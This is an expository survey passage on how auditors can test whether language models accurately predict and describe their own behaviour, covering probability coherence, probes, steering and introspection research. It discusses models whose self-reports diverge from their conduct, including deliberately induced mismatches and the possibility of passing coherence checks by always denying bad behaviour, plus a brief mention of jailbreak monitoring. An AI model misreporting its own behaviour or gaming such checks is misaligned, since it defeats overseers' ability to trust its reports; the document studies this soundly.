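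The way an auditor extracts probabilities also affects how coherent they are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a question and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.293 on average when they came from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, missed by only 0.064. But when Jev judged three mutually exclusive options one at a time, its probabilities added up to about 1.14. An auditor who asks separately whether an assistant would stick to its answer, give in or ask for a source could have the same problem.

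Estimates of a model's beliefs taken from inside the network can also contradict one another. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate how far 12 models treated factual claims, and conditionals of the form "Given x, P", as true, false or neither. The estimates fit together exactly in at most 0.21% of pairs of claims, but the typical correction needed was small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities and about 6 for the meanings of words. Exact coherence is a strict standard for noisy estimates, and some of the noise may come from the probes.

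Dies and colleagues then examined which beliefs survive when a model considers its other beliefs alongside them. Among claims a model held equally strongly, those that survived less often tended to shift more when a user disputed them. The pattern appeared in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although most individual effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that the relations between a model's beliefs could help predict when it will give in to a user, which no single confidence figure would show.

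Coherence also matters when a model receives new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models then changed their probabilities and compared this with the change their earlier probabilities implied. Larger models came closer to the implied change, but every model tested updated too little. Llama 3.1 8B made a little less than half the change it should have. The study tested pre-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, so today's assistants may behave differently. If they also update too little, an assistant that sees a record of its own failures will not raise its predicted chance of failing by enough.

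### Does coherence predict accuracy?

The evidence is mixed on whether coherence predicts accuracy well enough for an auditor to skip the behavioural test. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the product rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. The most obvious check, on complements, was of little use, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and error. These correlations arise partly because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

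Potash's result is more useful to an auditor because it holds within each model. Problems with larger residuals also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since inconsistent answers such as 10% and 26% cannot both be close to the truth. An auditor therefore has good reason to distrust an answer with a large residual, but much less reason to trust one just because its residual is small.

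Forcing answers to agree does not make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjustment made the forecaster more coherent on the rules they used for it, but did not reliably improve its coherence on other rules or its accuracy. They also point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks for complements, rewording and total probability. Such a forecaster fails the product rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

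### When separate conversations assume different things

Auditors usually ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model cannot adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. This makes contradictions much more common. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. In separate conversations, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions nearly vanished when it gave all 14 probabilities at once.

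Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. That seems right, but it makes the single-conversation result hard to use in an audit. If a model's earlier answer of 30% is in the conversation, it can subtract to get 70% for the complement, whatever it believes.

When a model predicts its own behaviour, it may also fill in a partly described situation differently in each conversation. The assistant in the running example may have imagined a mixed group of users when it said that 40% were experts, and ordinary members of the public when it gave its overall rate as 10%, which is correct for a group with no experts. All four of its answers could then be correct for the users it imagined each time, and the 16-point gap would not be evidence of a false belief about its own behaviour.

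Details that a question leaves unstated can make a large difference. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured behavioural tendencies in settings that included making first-person decisions, giving advice and carrying out tasks. For a given model and trait, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring settings differed by 23 points on average. If a model interprets one question as being about advice and the next as being about tasks, its answers could differ by that much without contradicting each other.

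Asking many times and averaging does not solve this. Suppose that in half of its conversations a model imagines a hospital, and in the other half a public helpline:

| | Experts among users | Gives in to experts | Gives in to an expert, as a share of all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Helpline | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 26% |

The answers within each conversation obey the product rule, but their averages do not. Multiplying the averages gives 50% × 40% = 20%, which is 6 points below the average joint probability, because the model gives in to experts more in the setting where they are more common. The average probabilities of an event and its complement still add up to 100%, so an auditor who relies on averaged answers should trust that check more than the product rule.

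Random variation of this kind cannot explain all incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions to 95% of the stock questions, and its answers were still incoherent. But those prompts contained all the data, so the model had little to imagine, whereas "if an expert disputes your answer" omits nearly all the details of the situation.

The simplest remedy is again to state the mixture of users. If every question says that 40 in 100 users are experts, an overall rate other than 26% contradicts the assistant's own stated rates for the two groups. Alternatively, the auditor could have the model describe the situation first, copy that conversation, and ask one question in each copy. The copies would share assumptions, but none would contain another's answer. Smolin and Wilder used this kind of branching to compare beliefs that share earlier reasoning.

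Some apparent contradictions come from how a model uses numbers. If a model says an event is 60% likely but turns down a bet that would be profitable at that probability, it may not understand the odds. Smolin and Wilder found that such mismatches were much rarer in the most capable models. Weaker models sometimes seemed to base all their answers on one underlying belief but express it inconsistently as probabilities, thresholds and odds.

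### Coherence about the model itself

The tests of probability rules described so far do not include questions about the model's own conduct. Research that does concern the model itself mostly checks whether its answers stay the same when they should, which is a looser requirement. Chen and colleagues' test of hypothetical consistency instead compares a model's prediction of its response with the actual response.

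In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models an impossible task. A system rejected every piece of data they submitted, each time for a new reason. The models had to rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool described as resetting their "processing state" and relieving strain, but it only returned a message. After using this tool, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, though they were no closer to success. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had smaller effects. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore the soothing language and report only on their progress.

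One weakness is that the tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it mostly when their ratings were unusually high, and such ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because ratings stayed lower for several actions and rose less over the whole session than in the control runs. Szeider also allows that the tool's description might change some real internal state, which the models then report correctly. Either way, an auditor could not use the ratings to track how the task was going.

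The formatting of a question can affect a model's answer more than its wording does. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how small open models came to describe themselves during training, using 40 test items and about 90,000 continuations. Removing the *chat template*, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, changed a trained model's self-description the most, more than any deliberate rewording of the questions. Šekrst suggests that the trained self-description belongs to an assistant character that the template calls up. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to large assistants, but it is a reason to use the deployment format when asking for self-predictions.

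Models can also describe themselves consistently and still be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that assistants do, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers, and gave them to each model 30 times. Answers to related items agreed closely, with reliability scores of at least 0.93 out of 1. But the self-reports correlated on average at only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' actual responses. Verbosity was the main exception, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that for several traits, the higher a model rated itself, the less it showed the trait.

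### Coherent answers that are all false

The table gives a measured rate for each question in the running example and the answers of two invented models.

| | Measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts among users | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Gives in to experts | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Gives in to others | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Gives in overall | 26% | 6% | 20% |

Model A's answers are perfectly coherent, since 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, but all of them are false. Model B's answers are inconsistent by 6 points, although three of them are exactly right. An auditor who chose between the models by coherence would therefore pick the less accurate one.

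Model A may have what Blandfort and Pawar call "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". Such a theory can be free of contradictions, so comparing the answers with one another cannot reveal that they describe some other assistant.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Contradictory beliefs make a person irrational, but whether they make a language model irrational is disputed. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that it depends on how developers trained the model. A false belief is defective, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so at least one must be defective. But the internal states of a model with only pre-training serve to predict text, which is full of contradictions. Such a model may be predicting text well even if it assigns a probability of 60% to both a claim and its negation. The paper calls such a model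 *arational*, meaning that the norms of rationality do not apply to it.

On their view, training for truthfulness changes this. If people reward true answers, the model's internal states acquire truth as an aim, and they can then count as beliefs that ought to cohere. To say how strong such a belief is, Hofweber and colleagues ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probabilities of assenting and dissenting replies:

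credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose a model has a 12% chance of answering yes, a 28% chance of answering no, and a 60% chance of saying that as an AI it cannot comment. Its credence in yes is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30. Ignoring the evasive replies is helpful for questions about the model itself, which it often evades. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this definition assumes the model does not lie.

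Their case for probabilistic coherence relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce about accuracy rather than betting. The score of a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The answers of 30% for giving in and 80% for holding firm score 1.13 if the assistant gives in and 0.13 if it holds firm. The coherent answers 25% and 75% score 1.125 and 0.125, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts, and that no set scores better than a coherent one in every case. An agent that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if it never bets.

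Pre-training still shapes models that developers have trained to be truthful, so it is hard to tell whether a contradiction is a failure of rationality or a success at modelling contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues think that separating the two would require models trained from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control. Filbry and colleagues note that Simon Goldstein makes the stronger argument that the way language models sample their stated probabilities rules out ideal rationality.

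These norms may not apply to a model's predictions about itself. A human rater can check whether a model has named the right capital of France, but usually doesn't know how often it gives in to experts. Training can then reward a self-description for sounding right, and Šekrst points out that nobody checks a model's internal states during this stage. If truth was never the standard for these answers, Hofweber and colleagues' argument gives little reason to expect them to cohere. An auditor can still use the checks, because stated rates that contradict one another under the same assumptions cannot all be correct, whether or not the norms apply.

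The dispute matters more to a developer who wants to train models to be coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass coherence checks without becoming more accurate. The easiest way to do this on questions about its own bad behaviour is to answer zero every time.

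## Evidence from inside the network

A model that answers zero to every question about its own bad behaviour can pass every coherence check, but its activations might still encode a higher estimate. To read that estimate, an auditor has to find a pattern of activation that represents a belief such as "if a physician disputes my answer, I will give in", and then show that the model itself relies on that pattern, which is much harder.

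### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier of the kind Dies and colleagues used. An auditor might use one to check whether an assistant's activations indicate that it is about to give in to a physician.

1. **Collect examples.** The auditor runs the assistant on perhaps 2,000 disputes and records whether it gives in.
2. **Save the activations.** For each dispute, the auditor stores a vector h, the several thousand numbers that one layer of the network holds for the last token of the prompt. At this point the assistant has not written anything.
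3. **Fit the probe.** A computer searches for weights w and a constant b that give high probabilities when the assistant gave in and low ones when it did not.
4. **Test the probe.** The auditor tries it on disputes that played no part in the fitting.

The probe's formula is

P(gives in) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability would be 73%. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. Moving h along it raises the probability, so an auditor can use *steering*, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs, and see what changes.

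### Four standards for a belief

A probe that predicts well may have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards are meant for beliefs about the world, such as that Paris is in France, and need some adjustment for conditional self-beliefs.

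*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings are mostly true on questions the model should get right. An auditor might start with easy ones, such as whether the assistant would reply in French to a user who writes in French. But a probe can score well on easy questions by tracking some other property that coincides with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that judged common facts with over 80% accuracy, but with only 40% to 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". For self-beliefs, "I would do this", "AI assistants generally do this" and "my developer approves of this" tend to be true together, so the auditor needs cases where some are true and others are false. Giving in to physicians is one such case, since models differ so much in how often they do it.

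*Coherence* means that the beliefs are consistent with each other and do not change when someone rewords the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the same method to work for logical combinations of sentences. Conditional beliefs cannot meet that demand in the usual way, because they are not ordinary propositions, but the auditor can still check them against the rules for conditional probability. Coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief, because other things can be coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" also gives a coherent set of answers, and "assistants in general would do this" would as well.

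*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works across subjects. If it held, an auditor could fit a probe on conduct that is easy to measure and then use it on conduct that is dangerous to stage. The evidence from ordinary facts is discouraging, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. For a self-belief, the decoding should also work both when a physician is really disputing the answer and when the auditor only asks about such a dispute. A probe that works only in the first case has probably detected the start of the behaviour rather than a belief about it.

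*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper instead, it was using that belief.

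An auditor can run a similar test for self-beliefs on the medical assistant that can book a human reviewer. The auditor alters the candidate representation and checks how often the assistant gives in, what it says about itself, and whether it books a reviewer.

| What changes | What the representation probably is |
|---|---|
| Only how often it gives in | A cause of the behaviour |
| Only what it says about itself | Part of its self-description |
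| What it says and whether it books a reviewer | A belief that it gives in |

### Predicting behaviour before the first word

Probes can already predict a good deal of behaviour. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on activations from the 18th of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, taken at the last token of the prompt. In one task, the model writes out its reasoning about a multiple-choice question and then picks an option, which the probe must predict before the reasoning starts.

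The probes' accuracy varied a lot between data sets, so Ashok and May let them predict only when confident. They drew on *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a classifier's scores into error bounds. The standard version works as follows. On each of n validation examples, compute the score

s = 1 − (probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did)

For an error rate of at most ε, the limit q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score. With 99 validation examples and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new prompt, the auditor keeps every possible behaviour whose score is at most q, and this set includes the right behaviour with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that the new prompt and the validation examples are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If users start to send different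 kinds of prompts, the guarantee no longer applies.

Ashok and May use a simpler rule for their probes. They pick the lowest confidence threshold above which the probe was right on at least 90% of the validation examples, and the probe makes no prediction for prompts below it. The theorem does not directly cover this rule, because a threshold can do better on the validation examples than on new prompts. The 90% is therefore better read as a target, and on one task accuracy fell to 84%.

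| Behaviour | Share of prompts with a confident prediction | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | 83% | Over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | 44% and 15% in two data sets | Over 90% |
| Failing to produce a required JSON format | Over 8% in two data sets, none in a third | At least 84% |

Using a probe's prediction in place of written reasoning whenever the probe was confident cut computation by an average of 65% across 27 classification data sets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The NeurIPS version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* also reports that an early-warning system built on the probes led to a 91% drop in successful jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to fit a probe, and probes did better on larger models.

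The limits matter more for an audit. The probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer, although the correlation was weak, and an agent's episode is far longer than any of these answers. They also performed close to chance when predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can find only what the network already encodes well, and a model that could tell its answer was wrong would probably have given another one.

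### Information that an outsider can read

Ashok and May's probes show that a model's activations contain information about what the model will do, but it remains open whether the model can use that information for anything other than producing that behaviour. Similarly, a cardiologist can sometimes see from a heart trace that a patient is likely to collapse, even though the patient may have no idea.

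The probe may have learned to recognise malicious requests rather than the model's intention to refuse. Malicious requests look different from harmless ones, so a classifier that reads only the prompt could predict many refusals.

A probe of this kind also needs the full prompt, so it can predict how the model will respond to a physician only after the physician has written. A conditional self-belief would have to be available before then. The method is therefore good for monitoring a deployed assistant but much less useful for finding out what the assistant expects of itself.

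### Steering what a model says and what it does

If a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour depend on the same representation, altering that representation should change both. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points but may hit a losing card, and in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire, scored for risk-taking, and a questionnaire about willingness to take specific risks.

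The researchers then built steering directions from several sources. Most come from the difference between the model's average activations under two contrasting conditions:

- **Descriptions of a person.** The contrast is between descriptions of risk-seeking and cautious people, or between broad personality profiles that never mention risk.
- **The model's own choices.** The contrast is between game positions where the model itself takes more risk and positions where it takes less.
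- **Instructions for the game.** The contrast is between commands such as "Take maximum risks" and their opposites.

The researchers added each direction at the same relative strength while the model played and, in separate runs, while it filled in the questionnaires. They compared the effects with those of random directions. An effect counted if it differed from the random average by more than 3.5 standard deviations and went the intended way.

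| Source of the direction | Cases where behaviour moved | Cases where self-reports moved |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Few; the median effect was only 1.8 standard deviations |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Each case combines one way of building the direction, one model, and one game or questionnaire. The 40 cases in the first row include both risk-specific descriptions and general personality profiles, which gave similar results. The own-choice directions had a median effect on behaviour of 42 standard deviations. Stronger steering did not make the description directions effective at changing behaviour.

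Instructions for the game moved both, but this apparent exception may be partly because commands such as "flip as many cards as possible" favour large numbers regardless of how the model assesses the risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions that represented such shortcuts, the instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the own-choice directions.

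The directions that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. Removing the components that one group shared with the other left 92% to 102% of the effects in place. However, blocking the other group's directions throughout the network, not just in the steering vector, reduced the effects much more, so the two may share some later processing. This test is hard to interpret because it can also damage the model's ability to answer at all.

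The researchers also deliberately made models' self-reports diverge from their behaviour by combining a behaviour direction with a self-report direction whose sign they had reversed. Reported and actual risk-taking then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

### Is there one shared self-model?

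These results count against a single internal setting for "how much risk I take" that controls both behaviour in the games and answers to the questionnaires. They fit the group's earlier finding that questionnaire answers only weakly matched behaviour, and they make it unlikely that prompt wording alone caused that weak match.

The own-choice directions changed what the models did but barely changed what they reported, and this is the more telling half of the result. If the models kept track of their own policies, their self-reports should have changed along with their behaviour. The other half is weaker evidence, because a direction that moves self-reports without moving behaviour could still be a belief about the self, just as a person can come to believe that they are daring without becoming any more so.

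The own-choice directions were very specific, and kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved from one game to the other. But the questionnaires covered risk in life generally. Neither included the question "how many cards would you turn over in this game?", which a steered model might have answered correctly. The study is therefore evidence against one general self-model of risk-taking in these four models, but not against narrow predictions of the kind that Binder and colleagues tested. A direct test would steer a model with an own-choice direction and ask it to predict the exact behaviour that the direction changes.

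Training might also build a connection that these models lack, since Betley and colleagues' models could often describe habits that fine-tuning had given them.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Researchers can also train a model to put facts about its computations into words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question:

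- **What does this direction respond to?** If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **What happens if someone replaces these activations?** While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the experimenters swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The answer must state whether the output changes, and to what.
- **What happens if someone removes part of the prompt?** The part is a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "Hint: B".

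For each kind, they ran the experiment to get the right answers, then fine-tuned an *explainer* model on those answers to predict the answers for new cases. The table shows how often each explainer was completely right about Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

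Qwen explained Qwen better than Llama did, which is evidence of privileged access. The last column comes closest to a conditional self-belief, because it concerns what the model would do with a different prompt. It is also the result that conflicts with the null result of Karvonen and colleagues.

Results on the first kind of question suggest that the advantage may come less from self-knowledge than from having similar activations. On directions from Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76 out of 100 as its own explainer, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B and a chat version of the same model both scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64 when the layer that translated activations between the two networks started from random values, and 74 when the researchers first fitted that layer to match the two networks' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations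 make a good explainer.

The training also changes the explainer's weights but not the target's, so a modified copy of Qwen is describing the original. An auditor can still learn facts about the original this way, but the original may not be able to report them itself.

### How activation readers work

Tools that turn activations into text also work by feeding activations to a language model. An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert a vector from the target network where the oracle would normally process a word, add a question such as "What is this model trying to do?", and train the oracle on cases where they know the answer. A *natural-language autoencoder* can be trained without known answers. One model writes a description of the vector, a second model reconstructs the vector from the description alone, and training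 rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. The description therefore has to capture much of what the vector contains, but it can also include details that the vector does not support.

Both tools write fluent text, so they can be right by guessing what a model would plausibly be thinking. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that standard tests of such tools can be solved without access to the target's activations. This may partly explain why neither tool helped predictors with the natural behaviour in CHIVE.

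### What changes when a model predicts itself

Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind self-predictions like GPT-5.2's in ethical dilemmas. Using the open model Qwen3-32B, they compared a run in which it answered a dilemma at once with a run in which it predicted what it would choose after reasoning.

The researchers used the *logit lens*, which shows the next tokens the network would favour if it stopped at a given layer. The two runs diverged at layer 60. They examined that layer's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on itself and the tokens before it. When the model answered at once, the last token's weight on itself was 0.059. When the model predicted its choice, that weight was 0.008, and the token's attention was spread more widely over the prompt.

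Copying the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate run produced 23.9% of the shift in preference between the two options. Naphade and colleagues call the mechanism *attention diffusion* and suggest that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning in writing.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the attention and measured the effect, but it leaves about three-quarters of the shift unexplained. Attention could also widen without any representation of the self. A request to consider the dilemma carefully might have the same effect, and a prompt that asks for a prediction may contain more words to attend to. Running the same analysis with the generic-subject control would help separate these possibilities.

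A second experiment suggests that models could learn to predict their own answers as a side effect of learning what to answer, without special training. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with random labels as its first or second word. Afterwards, the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training never included that question.

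### Noticing an injected concept

The best-known experiments on introspection concern a model's current internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called *concept injection*. For example, he got a direction for "all caps" by subtracting a Claude model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capital letters. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the direction to them in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

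Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In the all-caps example, the model said it detected an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed one. False alarms were close to zero, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). That paper also cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%. The 20% may therefore reflect how models normally answer such questions more than what they can detect.

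Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns the model's past intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say the word.

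Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says that failures remain the norm. His four criteria are that a report should be accurate, should depend on the state it describes, should not rely on the model reading its own output, and should come from an internal representation of that state. He admits that he has only indirect evidence for the last one.

### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the answer must not be recoverable from the input alone. The second is *second-order computation*, which requires the model to form a representation of one of its own representations. A system can use its activations to judge whether a film review is positive without examining its own representation of the review.

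Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments that gave a model sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then asked it to label new ones. Earlier researchers took success as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well when given only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. In a related test, models predicted how strongly their knowledge would compete with a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the models.

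Concept injection meets the first condition because the input contains no trace of the injection. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection but a strange prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often reported the strange prompts as injections too. Both models still failed to tell injections from strange prompts when given "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer.

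The simplest explanation is that these models detect oddness in general. The experiment could not include the Claude models that Lindsey tested, because outsiders cannot alter their activations. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models cannot introspect. They think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two cases, though even perfect accuracy would not prove second-order computation.

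Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reached a similar view in December after repeating the injection experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He considers the question open, but argues that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

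For an auditor, the second condition may be stricter than necessary. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have had privileged access by simulating their own responses, but say this would not meet the second condition. An auditor would still have learned something that another model could not have supplied. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, gives a definition closer to the practical question. It counts a process as introspection only if the process is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same or less computation. In their tests, models could appear to introspect on their own sampling temperature but did not meet this standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a result in which models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

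### Noticing a state and predicting conduct elsewhere

A model that could detect injected concepts perfectly would still not know from that ability how it would treat a physician. Someone can likewise notice that they feel dizzy without knowing that they faint at the sight of blood. The model can detect only activations that exist now, and the dispute with the physician has not happened yet. Conversely, a model that had read its own test results could predict its conduct well without being able to detect anything about its internal state.

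Asking a model to report its current state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, fitted probes for four states, such as interest and focus, in eight models, and asked the models to rate themselves from 0 to 9 during conversations. Where ratings and probe readings had a significant positive correlation, the reading from before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading from after the question. The question typically moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. An auditor who wants to compare a report with activations should therefore record the activations before asking, as well as during the answer.

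Simulation could connect the two abilities. When a model considers "if a physician disputed your answer", the imagined dispute might produce activations like those of a real one, and the model might base its prediction on them. An auditor could test this by fitting a probe on real disputes and applying it while the model answers the hypothetical question. If the probe detected the same tendency, the auditor could then steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its prediction and its decision to book a reviewer both changed. If they did, that would be evidence of a belief about conduct elsewhere, by the standards of uniformity and use. None of these experiments carried out the full test.

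## When a self-prediction changes the behaviour it predicts

Making a self-prediction may change the behaviour it predicts, but an auditor who compares the prediction with a behaviour rate assumes that it doesn't. A model may act on a prediction it made earlier in the conversation, an operator may rewrite the instructions because of the prediction, and training a model to predict itself may change its behaviour. Philosophers have argued for decades about the extreme case, in which an agent predicts an act while still deciding whether to do it.

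### Betting on one's own choice

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses about an agent choosing among options. The weak thesis is that the agent gives no option a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that it gives the options no probabilities at all. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, which Levi sums up as deliberation crowding out prediction. If they are right, an assistant that is deciding whether to give in to a physician has no degree of belief about whether it will.

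Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, relies on the same link between probabilities and bets as Dutch books do:

1. If an agent has a probability for an act, it equals the agent's *betting rate*. This is the price of a bet divided by its prize, when the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet.
2. An agent that bets on its own act can win by doing the act, and it is certain that it will do whatever is best.
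3. It therefore accepts the bet whenever the net gain (prize minus price) is large enough to make the act its best option, whatever the ratio of price to prize.
4. So it has no betting rate for the act, and no probability.

Suppose an assistant gains 4 points more by holding its answer than by giving in. If a bet on giving in has a stake of 10 points and returns 15, the assistant gains 5 points by winning, so it should take the bet and give in. If the stake is 4 and the return is 6, it gains only 2, so it should decline. The ratio of stake to return is two-thirds in both cases, so no betting rate can explain why the assistant accepts one bet and refuses the other.

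Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his own version:

1. Probabilities equal fair betting rates.
2. If someone offers the assistant a bet that it will hold its answer, it has four options: hold or give in, with or without the bet.
3. Holding with the bet is at least as good as any other option at every price up to the full prize, because an assistant that holds collects the prize. Its fair price is therefore the full prize, and its betting rate is 1.
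4. So the assistant is certain that it will hold.
5. If an agent is certain that it will not do something, doing it is not one of its options.
6. So only the best options are ever available, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi finds the last step unacceptable, so he gives up the assumption that the assistant has probabilities for its options. He says an agent could have such probabilities without contradiction, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" that played no part in its decision.

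### Replies to the argument

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's second step undermines the weak thesis. If an assistant is certain it will do what is best, and can work out what that is, it is certain what it will do. He also argues, against Levi, that accepting a package does not mean accepting each part of it. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if they doubt they will change lanes. Similarly, an assistant that doubts it will hold should not pay the full prize for a bet on holding.

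Levi answers that holding with the bet is a single option under the assistant's control, which leaves no room for that doubt. That seems right for the case he describes. But if the assistant can win a bet by deciding to, the bet reveals what the assistant prefers, and it is hard to see how it could also measure what the assistant expects.

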